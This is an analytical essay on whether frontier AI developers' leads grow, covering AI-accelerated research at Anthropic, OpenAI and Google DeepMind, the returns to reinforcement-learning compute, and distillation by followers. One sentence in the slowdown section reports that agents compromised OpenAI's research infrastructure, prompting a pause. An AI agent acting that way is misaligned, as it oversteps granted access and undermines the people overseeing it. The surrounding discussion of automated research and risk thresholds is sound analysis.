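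Leaks also limit the effect. If a follower learns every new method six months after the leader finds it, and can afford to use it, the follower will stay six months behind however fast the leader works. If the leader doubled its speed, the gap would grow to 14 points and then stop growing.

The outcome therefore depends on how much more the leader's AI speeds up research than the AI available to its followers. If each month of lead makes the leader's research 1% faster than a follower's, a six-month lead grows by only about three weeks in the first year. If each month of lead makes it 5% faster, the lead doubles in 14 months. The measurements that companies published in 2026 don't show which figure is closer to the truth, because each compares a company with its own past rather than with a competitor.

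### Shares of work and completed tasks

According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), Anthropic estimated that in August Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February, and took part in more than 90%. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings from its own models.

The 26% figure is a share of work and doesn't directly measure how much Claude sped up research. If Claude had done that 26% with no human effort and changed nothing else, the remaining work would have taken 74% of the time, and research would have gone about 1.35 times as fast. The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with most of the rest, or smaller, because people still have to supervise the work Claude leads and experiments still have to wait for chips.

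OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that in October agents completed 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours without help, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI acknowledged that some of the improvement may have come from changes in which tasks researchers chose to hand over to agents.

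The results varied by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks in monitoring training runs, but at only 25% of tasks in writing code for the systems that run finished models. A Russian news report, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), reports a 29% success rate for building environments to train and test models. Environments are one of the main costs of reinforcement learning for agents, so OpenAI's own agents had not yet eliminated that cost.

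An earlier OpenAI report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026), found that by mid-August the research organization was using 3.1 agent-workdays, each eight hours of an agent running, for every workday of human labor. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described this as more than three days of research output, but some of the hours agents run produce nothing useful. More than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the OpenAI report also needed a person to step in at least once.

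In a survey of 101 members of OpenAI's research staff, the median respondent was willing to give up 30% of their team's compute to keep their coding agents for three months. If a team does as well with agents and 70% of its compute as it does with all its compute and no agents, having agents is equivalent to having about 43% more compute. That is a modest advantage compared with the estimated sixteenfold American lead over China in training compute. The advantage over competitors would be smaller still, since they have agents too. However, the survey question was hypothetical, and agents have improved quickly.

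People also still supplied most of the important ideas. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra, a model from September 2026. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, pretraining researchers had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was their own but worked well only after Codex suggested a change. The researchers responsible for later training stages, including reinforcement learning, still credited people with all the ideas they named.

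### Whether models are improving faster

If AI help is speeding up research, capability should be rising faster than before. METR looked for this at Anthropic between August and October 2026, using the company's internal version of the Epoch index. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the main result, which is that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). After allowing for other kinds of uncertainty, METR concluded that progress on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled in speed, but said it would not be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3.

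METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, but stressed how uncertain that share was. On these figures, AI help alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. METR also thought that other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. This is consistent with nostalgebraist's suggestion that Anthropic had just begun large-scale reinforcement learning. Such a change could speed up a company's progress without giving it an advantage that keeps growing.

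METR said its figure could be too high because the index covers tasks whose results are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic's redactions also make the figure hard to verify.

Staff gave much higher estimates of their own productivity. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of Anthropic's best internal model thought AI made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these answers, which came partly from informal Slack polls, very weak evidence. The answers could still be consistent with a doubling in overall speed. If AI made 55% of the work 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, research as a whole would go twice as fast. OpenAI likewise expects that the tasks hardest to automate in its own research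 will take up more of people's time and slow down the rest.

Capability has accelerated much less at OpenAI than at Anthropic. On OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index, frontier capability has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with the 14 points a year that Epoch AI measured from late 2024. That is only 17% faster, even though OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily.

Google DeepMind at first found no significant acceleration. Decrypt reported in October 2026 that AI was writing most of the company's production code, but that the company's internal capability index had kept rising at a steady rate. One new model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organizational investment. But in an interview reported by The News International in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called recursive self-improvement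 a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The effect may have grown between the two statements, or Kavukcuoglu may have meant something broader than a faster rise in the index. The October finding is stronger evidence because it came from a measurement.

The differences between the three companies are hard to explain under the simplest version of the argument, which is that having a very good model is enough to speed up research. All three have strong models of their own and use them to write code, so if that version were right, their progress should have accelerated by similar amounts. Anthropic may use its models better, or its earlier progress may have been further below what it could have achieved. The measurements also differ, since METR's figure includes models that Anthropic had not released.

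### Models that competitors cannot use

A developer can use a new model as soon as it is good enough, while outsiders have to wait for its release. The newsletter The Rundown AI considers this a substantial competitive advantage, though it adds that OpenAI's figures include no controlled comparison with competitors.

METR's assessment covered three Anthropic models that were unreleased at the time, codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July 2026, Model 3 between August and September, and Model 4 between September and October. The chart that Kaplan published in December also includes three internal models.

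Counting internal models raises the measured rate of progress. Anthropic had earlier reported an acceleration of about 1.7 times, and METR's figure rose to 1.9 because it included the newer internal models. These models also make it hard to argue that Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old pace. Mowshowitz observes that someone who looked only at public models could argue this.

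Public comparisons can therefore understate a leader's advantage. Cloutier and colleagues estimated that Anthropic waited 114 days between finishing Mythos and releasing Fable. A developer improving at 14 points a year gains 4.4 points in that time, and one improving 1.9 times as fast gains 8.3 points. The follower's own delay offsets part of this effect. If a leader waits four months before release and a follower waits one, a public comparison makes the follower look three months closer than it is.

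Amodei has said that Anthropic gave up part of a lead of several months by holding back Mythos. In a later essay, quoted by Mowshowitz, he wrote more generally that Anthropic had at times given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for its mission. But withholding a model can help a company's research lead even as it shrinks its commercial lead. While Anthropic kept Mythos off the market, it lost sales and gave competitors time to release similar models. Its own researchers could still use Mythos, though, and competitors could neither work with it nor distill its outputs.

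METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data. It found that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring," according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's mid-July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

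### Selling the advantage

Developers need revenue, so they eventually sell access to most of their strong models. A competitor's engineers can then use those models to write code and analyze experiments, unless the seller refuses to serve them. Followers can also use open-weight models. The advantage a leader gets from its own AI therefore depends on how much better its newest internal model is than the best model a follower can buy or download.

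If Anthropic's research goes 1.9 times as fast as before and a follower's doesn't speed up, Anthropic gains nearly 11 months of the follower's progress in a year. If the follower can speed up its own research 1.5 times with models it buys, Anthropic gains only about three months. The 1.5 is hypothetical, but the calculation has to allow for some speedup by the follower, which can't be estimated from METR's measurement alone.

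A follower would also need a lot of money to use AI on the same scale. At list prices, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, four times as much as in mid-August. Over 250 working days, that is $600,000 per researcher, or $60 million a year for a team of 100. The heaviest tenth of users each used at least $23,000 a day. OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models, but a competitor that buys them may have to. Google could easily afford this. A small company with few chips could use the same models, but not as much, so the leader's advantage from its AI would come partly from its compute.

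Compute may become even more important if AI takes over more of the work. The Decoder describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI fully improves itself and only compute limits the pace. In that scenario, a follower could not make up for a shortage of chips by hiring better researchers. Today's agents still depend on people to choose most of the problems. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares the stages of automation to a career, in which a junior employee carries out a specified task and a senior one decides which problems are worth working on.

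### Slowing down on purpose

Leaders can also choose not to use all their advantage. On 12 September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow the improvement of its models so that safety work could catch up. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Trump disagreed with it. Pachocki had called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules a few days earlier.

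Anthropic postponed a pretraining run and adopted a 14-day wait before using a new model for capability research. The wait slows its research only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model and lose only the new model's improvement over it. If a new model makes research 10% faster than the old one, a 14-day wait loses less than a day and a half of progress. Postponing a pretraining run can slow research much more because it delays the new model, although researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait.

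OpenAI's experience shows why a partial pause may slow research less than it seems to. In the summer of 2026, after agents compromised its research infrastructure, the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 7 August it placed further security restrictions on Astra, because early evidence suggested the model might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but OpenAI made up for about 85% of that fall by assigning more chips to other models.

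The effect of a slowdown on a lead also depends on who takes part. If one company slows down alone, all of its competitors gain on it. If the leading American companies slow down together, they can keep their positions relative to each other, but developers outside the agreement gain on all of them. Amodei opposes a complete pause partly because authoritarian states might then develop powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei also thinks the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions, and wants tighter controls on chips to help keep it there.

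## What more reinforcement learning compute buys

Chip controls can protect a lead only if extra computation keeps producing better models. Amodei's forecast also assumes this. If the gains from reinforcement learning (RL) flatten out, a follower can get almost the same model for a fraction of the money.

Outsiders had little evidence either way in January 2025. In October 2025, Khatri and colleagues, working largely at Meta, published results from more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments on how a model's success rate depends on RL compute.

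### A curve that levels off

They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on a collection of about 53,000 math problems, after setting 1,000 of them aside. Every 100 steps, the model tried each of the 1,000 problems 16 times. After an initial phase, its average success rate followed an S-shaped curve:

R_C − R_0 = (A − R_0) × 1 / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B).

C is the RL compute used so far, and R_C is the success rate at that point. R_0 is the success rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the success rate the model would approach with unlimited RL compute, so A − R_0 is the largest possible gain. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of that gain. The exponent B determines how steeply the curve climbs.

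The largest run took 100,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the rest. The fitted values were 0.645 for A, 1.70 for B and 10,909 GPU-hours for C_mid. With these values, the model had made 93% of its possible gain after 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% after 100,000. The second half of the run therefore added at most about three percentage points to the success rate.

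A power law, the usual formula for pretraining, did much worse. From the same data, it predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the real success rate levelled off near 65%.

The middle of an S-curve looks almost straight on a chart with a logarithmic compute scale. OpenAI's charts for o1 show a nearly straight rise, and so does Amodei's example of models that solve 20%, 40% and 60% of coding tasks. Both could be the middle of a curve that later levels off.

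### Two developers on the same curve

Suppose a leader always has ten times a follower's RL compute, and both train the same model on the same tasks. The table uses the formula with B = 1, and both budgets grow tenfold with each row.

| Follower's RL compute | Follower's share of the possible gain | Leader's share | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of C_mid | 1% | 9% | 8 points |
| 10% of C_mid | 9% | 50% | 41 points |
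| C_mid | 50% | 91% | 41 points |
| 10 times C_mid | 91% | 99% | 8 points |

A tenfold compute advantage gives a small lead at low budgets, a large one at middling budgets and a small one again at high budgets. The upper rows, where the lead grows as budgets rise, fit Amodei's account, while the lower rows, where it shrinks, fit the view that followers catch up. The lead shrinks faster when the curve is steeper. With an exponent of 1.92, which Khatri and colleagues found for their standard recipe, the last step would cut the lead from 49 points to about one.

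Khatri and colleagues wrote about how to train models and did not discuss competition, so applying their formula to one developer's lead over another is an inference. This inference also assumes that the developers keep working on tasks they have nearly mastered.

A small lead on short tasks can mean a large lead on long ones. Suppose both developers' models start at 0% and have a ceiling of 100% on a single step, so the percentages in the table are their success rates on that step. A task of 20 steps succeeds only if every step does. When the follower is at 50% and the leader at 91%, the follower almost never completes the long task and the leader completes it 15% of the time. After both spend ten times more, the follower is at 91% and the leader at 99%, so they complete the long task 15% and 82% of the time. The lead on single steps has fallen from 41 points to 8, while the lead on the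 long task has grown from 15 points to 67.

### What raises the ceiling

The formula holds for a fixed model and fixed training data, but developers can change both. The table shows some of the values Khatri and colleagues fitted. They estimate the error margin on the ceiling at about 0.02.

| Training run | Ceiling A | GPU-hours to reach half the possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard recipe, 8 billion parameters | 0.610 | 2,542 |
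| Longer answers | 0.645 | 11,272 |
| Larger batches of answers | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Larger base model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

Longer answers and larger batches raised the ceiling, but the model then needed more than four times as much compute to get halfway to it. A developer with only enough compute for a short run may do better with short answers and small batches, despite their lower ceiling. Extra compute can therefore allow a higher ceiling as well as faster progress towards an existing one.

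The larger base model, Meta's Llama 4 Scout, made the biggest difference. It uses 17 billion parameters per token, and it overtook the smaller model with a sixth of the RL compute. A developer with a better base model can spend less on RL and still get a better result, though it has to pay for the pretraining.

The coding company Cursor found a similar effect in a commercial product. Rush, in *A technical report on Composer 2*, says lowering the pretraining loss improved the model's performance after RL. Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot, and continued pretraining it on a lot of code. A company without its own base model can therefore still benefit from better pretraining, as long as somebody releases a good base model.

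### Better recipes

Developers with equal compute can also get different results because they use different methods. Khatri and colleagues compared ScaleRL, their own combination of methods, with versions of the recipes from DeepSeek, Mistral and MiniMax, and with DAPO, an improved form of GRPO. ScaleRL had the highest ceiling. The DeepSeek-style run became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours, when too many answers were hitting the length limit.

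MiniMax's numerical-precision fix alone raised one recipe's success-rate ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Suppose two developers have equal compute and both start at a success rate of zero, with B = 1, but only one knows about the fix. Once each has used about six times C_mid, the developer with the fix passes 0.52, a level the other can't reach with any amount of compute.

But the fix mattered much less in a recipe that was already good. When Khatri and colleagues removed it from ScaleRL, the small model did almost as well, though the fix still helped Scout. They also removed the other improvements one at a time, and most of the resulting recipes had ceilings within the margin of error of each other. Know-how therefore makes the most difference between a poor recipe and a good one, and several good recipes reach about the same ceiling.

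The fix also shows how publication can erase such advantages. MiniMax, a follower, found and published it, and researchers at Meta, a much richer company, adopted it within months.

Finding a good training recipe takes more compute than using it. Khatri and colleagues' experiments took over four times as much compute in total as their largest single run. Some methods that look best in short tests have a lower maximum performance, so a developer without enough compute for longer tests may choose the wrong one. Khatri and colleagues reduced this problem by showing how to predict a run's final performance from its first half, and they released the code for fitting the performance curves.

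### More problems to learn from

Extra compute also runs out of things to teach if the set of training problems stays the same. Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *IsoCompute Playbook*, used about 120,000 hours on Nvidia's H200 chips to study how to divide an RL budget. They measured it by the total number of answers the model writes during training:

total answers = problems per step × attempts per problem × number of steps.

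With a larger budget, making more attempts at each problem worked best, up to a limit. On 6,000 fairly easy problems, performance improved up to 512 attempts per problem, and using as many as 2,048 didn't improve it further. With only 500 problems, the limit was 256. At 512, the model began to overfit, getting better at the training problems but worse at new ones.

Cheng and colleagues argue that we should expect such a limit when the base model and the problems stay the same. They compare it to pretraining, where a larger model needs more text. The mix of problems matters too. A model trained only on problems it could not initially solve became much worse at easier ones, and adding some easier problems mostly prevented this.

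The paper does not discuss competition either, but its results are relevant to it. A leader needs a growing supply of suitable problems to get full value from a growing budget. Environments for agents are expensive to build, so money still helps. A follower can use the published rules to avoid wasting a small budget. The general pattern held for all three base models tested, though the best number of attempts differed between them.

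### Ord's comparison with longer thinking

A developer can use compute for more RL or to let the finished model think for longer. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, compared the returns from each, starting with the two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1. Both charts cover roughly a hundredfold range of compute. Accuracy on the AIME contest rises from about 20% to 80% as inference compute grows, but only from about 33% to 66% as RL compute grows.

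The RL line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in compute. A rise from 20% to 80% takes 100 times as much inference compute or 10,000 times as much RL compute. In general, multiplying RL compute by some factor gives the same gain as multiplying inference compute by the square root of that factor.

Ord checked this against later models. In a chart from the launch of o3, a 10,000-fold increase in RL compute took accuracy from about 26% to 88%. The finished o3, with ten times as much RL compute as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to match o1's scores. The rule predicts this, since the square root of ten is a little over three. GPT-5 in turn needed about a third as many tokens as o3 on two other benchmarks. This would fit another tenfold increase in RL compute, but OpenAI has not said whether there was one.

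These returns were still worthwhile while RL was a small part of training, because scaling it up added little to total compute. In Ord's illustration, if o1's total training compute was 1.01 times its pretraining compute and o3's was 1.1 times, the tenfold increase in RL raised the total by only 9%. Once RL takes as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5, from twice the pretraining compute to 11 times. In the original version of his essay, *How Well Does RL Scale?*, Ord expected at most one more tenfold increase before scaling RL added much to total compute. A month later, he allowed for a tenfold or a hundredfold increase.

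Ord also made a much rougher comparison with pretraining. From GPT-1 to GPT-4, each new model used about 100 times as much pretraining compute as the last. Earlier research suggests that using 1,000 times as much inference compute would have a similar effect to one of those steps. By the square-root rule, achieving that effect through RL would take a million times as much RL compute, which no developer could afford.

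Ord's main concern was the cost of using AI, because a developer pays for training once but pays for longer thinking with every answer. Although Ord does not draw this conclusion, the rule also implies that a follower could make up for a lead in RL compute by letting its model think longer. If all of America's roughly sixteenfold advantage over China in training compute applied to RL, it would help about as much as letting a model think four times as long, which is worth some 18 to 20 points on the AIME for models in the middle of the curve.

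The leader could make its model think longer too. A follower that needs four times as many tokens for every answer also needs more chips to serve the same number of customers, so weak returns to RL would make chips less decisive in training but more important for running models.

### The information in a score

Ord argues in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) that the returns are weak because RL gives the model very little information to learn from. In pretraining, the model has to predict each new token of text, and Ord estimates that each token supplies at most 16 bits of information at first and about 3 bits during most of training.

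A score of right or wrong for a whole answer supplies at most one bit. If the model succeeds with probability *p*, the average is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

bits. This is one bit when the model is right half the time, but only 0.08 bits when it is right 1% of the time. The model may write 10,000 tokens to get that one score, or perhaps a million for a long task as an agent.

DeepSeek's R1-Zero generated 5.3 million answers during training. Each was scored right or wrong, which gives at most one bit, so the scores supplied at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte. At 3 bits per token, the 14.8 trillion tokens of pretraining supplied about 5.5 terabytes. The pretraining run was much longer, but it still supplied about 300,000 times as much information per GPU-hour as RL did.

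Yet those scores helped raise R1-Zero's accuracy on the AIME about fivefold, so the amount of information is a poor guide to how much a model gains from it. Ord accepts much of this objection. Knowing whether a solution works is far more useful than knowing the exact wording of a careless web comment. Ord also notes that the figures are upper limits on what a model can learn, and that a grader could supply more than one bit by giving partial credit.

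Ord suggests that RL teaches a narrow range of skills very well. Google DeepMind's early game-playing systems became far better than people at individual games, but training on one game usually made it harder for them to learn another. Pretraining, by contrast, covers almost every subject at once. If Ord is right, a reasoning model should improve most on the kinds of tasks its developer trained it for.

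There is some evidence for this. Epoch AI found that AI progress had sped up on three of the measures it examined, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where programs can easily check answers. It found no speed-up on a machine-learning test without external tools, though it had too little earlier data to be sure. SemiAnalysis gives a counterexample, saying that models became good at working out where a photograph was taken without being explicitly trained to do so. But Epoch's comparison of reasoning models found almost no gain on a test of that skill.

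The newsletter Big Technology predicts that different companies' models will differ more as each company chooses which activities to train for. If so, two developers could spend the same amount and lead in different kinds of work, and a single index would not show the difference.

### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) agreed with Ord that letting a model think longer is often more efficient than giving it more RL, if the model can solve the task at all, and that RL helps largely by making longer outputs useful. It disagreed about how long the extra inference cost would last and how firmly anyone could know the returns to RL.

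The cost of reaching a given level of capability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to reach roughly 27% accuracy in April 2025. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Epoch estimated that costs generally fall very roughly five- to tenfold a year. At tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later.

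Epoch cautioned that the fall in costs may slow, and that benchmarks may exaggerate it by overstating the abilities of small models trained on the outputs of larger ones. It made no claim about how falling costs affect one developer's lead over another. Lower costs help a follower reach an old level of capability cheaply, but they also help the leader reach the next one, so we can't tell from falling costs alone which developer gains more.

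Epoch's objection to the 10,000-fold figure is stronger. Ord had to read slopes from a few points on charts from which OpenAI had removed most of the compute figures. OpenAI also had little reason to use RL compute efficiently while RL was a small part of the budget. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, the success rate climbed more than twice as steeply with ScaleRL as with GRPO, DeepSeek's algorithm.

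If OpenAI had doubled its own slope in the same way, the 10,000-fold increase in Ord's calculation would shrink to a hundredfold one, and scaling up RL would help as much as scaling up thinking time by the same factor. That is too optimistic as a general estimate, because Khatri and colleagues used far less compute than OpenAI and their GRPO run was unstable. OpenAI's recipe for o3 may already have been much better than the one in that run. Still, the example shows that Ord's figure depends on one company's methods at one time.

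With a steeper slope, a developer would still reach the flat part of the curve, but sooner. It would then need harder problems or a better base model to keep improving.

### When the cheap increases would end

In a 2025 analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You forecast that growth in RL compute would soon slow. He calculated that if tenfold increases like the one from o1 to o3 continued every three to five months, RL would use as much compute as the largest training runs within about a year. After that, it could grow only as fast as total training compute, which was increasing about fourfold a year. Progress in reasoning models might slow at the same time.

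Forecasters had to guess how much compute RL was using at the start of its fast growth. The main evidence was Ege Erdil's estimate that R1's RL training used 6 × 10²³ FLOP. The largest training runs use more than 10²⁶, so RL compute could grow tenfold a little over two times before reaching that scale. DeepSeek's later figures imply that R1's RL training used at most one-eighteenth of Erdil's estimate. Starting from that lower figure would delay the end of the fast growth by about four to six months.

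Josh You also looked at two smaller models and warned that a model's scores don't show how much RL compute went into it. RL for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra used less than 1% of the compute used to pretrain its base model, and for Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning the figure was less than 0.01%. Both models scored well, but both had first learned from the outputs of other reasoning models.

Josh You thought that a shortage of good problems could end compute growth sooner, and that research might cost much more than the final run. He also considered it possible that better data and algorithms had caused most of the progress so far, in which case models could keep improving after compute growth slowed.

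### The increases so far

Public information about RL increases covers only a few models. The last column uses scores from Epoch AI on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Models | Later release | Increase in RL compute | Gain in ECI points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 to o3 | April 2025 | about tenfold | 4.5 |
| Grok 3 to Grok 4 | July 2025 | about tenfold | 8.7 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | August 2025 | perhaps tenfold (Ord's inference) | 3.2 |
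| Composer 1 to Composer 1.5 | February 2026 | twentyfold | no score |

xAI reached the limit that You described within months. A chart from the launch of Grok 4 suggests that RL took about as much compute as pretraining. In November 2025, Ord thought that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached this point but were probably close.

Cursor went further with its Composer coding models. *Introducing Composer 1.5* (2026) reports that the company increased RL twentyfold on the same pretrained model, and that post-training used more compute than had gone into pretraining. Performance kept rising on Cursor's own test of real programming problems, especially the difficult ones. Cursor did not say how large the base model was, and exceeding its pretraining compute would be less impressive if it was small. Still, the result shows that a fixed base model can keep improving for a long time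 if its developer has enough suitable tasks.

The gains in the table reflect every change between the models, not just RL, and the uncertainty ranges are several points wide. But OpenAI's models offer a fairly good comparison if SemiAnalysis is right that o1, o3 and GPT-5 all used GPT-4o as their base. On Epoch's scores, o1 gained about 13 points over GPT-4o, o3 gained 4.5 over o1, and GPT-5 gained 3.2 over o3. Each step involved a large increase in RL, so the shrinking gains are consistent with a curve that levels off.

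OpenAI gained the 4.5 points between o1 and o3 in four months, while increasing RL compute tenfold. That is almost exactly the usual pace of 14 points a year. If each tenfold increase is worth 4.5 points and RL compute can grow only fourfold a year, that growth alone would add fewer than three points a year.

### What happened in 2026

Indirect evidence, the only kind available, suggests that RL compute at the leading closed developers did not keep growing tenfold every few months in 2026. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the computing capacity of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. That is 3.3-fold a year, close to the rate that Josh You expected to become the limit on RL compute growth.

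Anthropic's disclosures also suggest that RL compute has grown more slowly than tenfold every four months. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's clarification that its figure of less than 10²⁶ operations for most 2026 Claude models includes RL. Even if o3 used only about as much RL compute as R1-Zero (roughly 10²² operations, if R1-Zero's answers averaged 7,000 tokens), tenfold growth every four months would bring a model released in November 2026 to more than 5 × 10²⁶. The figure does not cover every model, so Anthropic's largest models may have come closer to that pace.

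You was probably right that the rapid growth would end. That might have slowed progress, but progress did not slow at OpenAI, and it sped up at Anthropic. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's speedup. According to Mowshowitz, METR saw no diminishing returns strong enough to stop progress from speeding up further, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

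The best explanation is that developers moved to new curves by finding better methods, training on harder tasks and building stronger base models. The large fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss in 2026 shows the improvement in base models. Extra RL compute on the same model and tasks would have improved performance much less. This weakens the simplest argument that the biggest spender will stay ahead, which is that it can just run the same training for longer. But several of the changes that raise the performance ceiling also need a lot of compute.

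Developers can also still use RL to improve an existing base model. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, says Kaplan warned that limiting only pretraining could push developers to rely more on RL. His warning suggests he thinks RL still produces meaningful gains.

Cursor's plans show how a company can come to need more compute even when RL keeps improving its models. For Composer 2.5, released in May 2026, Cursor kept Kimi K2.5 as the base and trained on harder tasks in more complex environments. It is working with SpaceXAI to train its next, much larger model from scratch at Colossus 2, with ten times as much total compute.

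## Whether followers can keep up without equal compute

Few followers can get ten times as much compute, as Cursor did. The others need a way to make a good reasoning model with far less compute. The best-known way is distillation, which gives a follower some of the results of a leader's reinforcement learning (RL). For most of 2026, Chinese developers could also rent American-designed chips in other countries. Both options became harder in the autumn, and the first reports of delays give some idea of how much those developers had relied on them.

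### Copying solutions instead of searching for them

In RL, a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts writes about 1,000 answers for each success it can learn from. A stronger model may solve the same problem on the first try. A follower that has the stronger model's solution can train its own model to predict that solution token by token, as in pretraining, so the model learns from every step. Training on finished text also uses chips more efficiently than generating new text.

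DeepSeek compared the two methods on Qwen2.5-32B, an Alibaba base model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy with RL on math, code and science questions for more than 10,000 steps. It fine-tuned another copy on 800,000 examples generated with R1. *DeepSeek-R1* gives the results for single attempts:

| Test | Trained with RL | Distilled from R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% |
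| MATH-500 (easier mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 55.0% | 62.1% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% |

The RL run was a reasonably strong baseline, performing about as well as QwQ-32B-Preview, Alibaba's own reasoning model of the same size. It also took more computation than distillation. The model wrote over 5 million answers during RL, while the distilled copy went through its 800,000 examples two or three times. If the texts were equally long on average, RL took more than three times as many operations, and the difference in chip time was probably larger.

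A follower also has to get the solutions. R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens per problem on a set of 2024 math contests, so 800,000 solutions of that length come to about 7 billion tokens. They would cost about $106,000 at $15 per million tokens, the list price for output from Moonshot's Kimi K3. That is a little over a third of the $294,000 DeepSeek spent turning its base model into R1. The saving grows as RL gets more expensive, because the price of a model's answers doesn't rise in proportion to what its developer spent on RL. If a leader spends hundreds of millions of dollars on RL, a follower can still buy answers for a tiny fraction of that. Agent tasks cost more to copy because they are longer, and 800,000 of them at a million tokens each would cost $12 million.

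Distillation is especially useful for small models. DeepSeek's first attempts at RL on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters did not meaningfully improve their AIME scores, because the models started repeating themselves as their answers got longer. A 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 solved 55.5% of the AIME problems. Oat-Zero, which the Singapore group trained with RL from the same base model, solved 43.3%, though its training was short.

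### Why copying stops at the teacher

A student model learns by giving higher probabilities to the text its teacher wrote. Its average loss on that text is

L = H + D,

where H is the loss the teacher itself would have on the text, and D measures how much the student's probabilities differ from the teacher's. D is never negative, and it is zero only when the probabilities are the same. Perfect training would therefore produce a copy of the teacher, and real training usually produces something weaker. The distilled 32-billion-parameter model was seven points behind R1 on the AIME and nine behind on graduate-level science. Its competitive programming rating was 1691, against R1's 2029.

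A follower could become a little more reliable than its teacher by checking the teacher's answers and training only on the correct ones. R1 solved 79.8% of AIME problems on one attempt, but it solved 90.0% at least once in 64 attempts. The follower would still have no correct solutions to copy for the other 10%. It would also need its own questions and a program to check the answers, as it would for RL.

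Distillation can also prepare a model for RL, because a model learns nothing from a question in RL if all its attempts fail. Yue and colleagues found that training a small model on R1's outputs let it solve problems that its base model could not, so later RL can use more hard questions. DeepSeek did not apply RL to its distilled models but expected that doing so could improve them substantially. Nvidia later improved the smallest of them substantially in its ProRL run.

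DeepSeek concluded that distillation is economical and effective, but that going further may still require stronger base models and more RL. A follower also can't copy a model before its developer releases it, though it can start very quickly afterward. Anthropic reports in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that MiniMax, which was collecting outputs from Claude, switched to Anthropic's new model within 24 hours of its release.

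### Kimi K3 and the accusation against Moonshot

The strongest follower of mid-2026 showed how hard it is to tell copying from original work. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) introduced an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, more than four times as many as DeepSeek-V3. Much of the model's network is divided into 896 parts called experts, and it uses 16 of them for each token. Moonshot said that changes to the architecture, training methods and data had made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient at turning compute into capability as Kimi K2, from a year earlier. It acknowledged that K3 was weaker than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and independent tests cited in *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (Shen, 2026) put it just behind those two.

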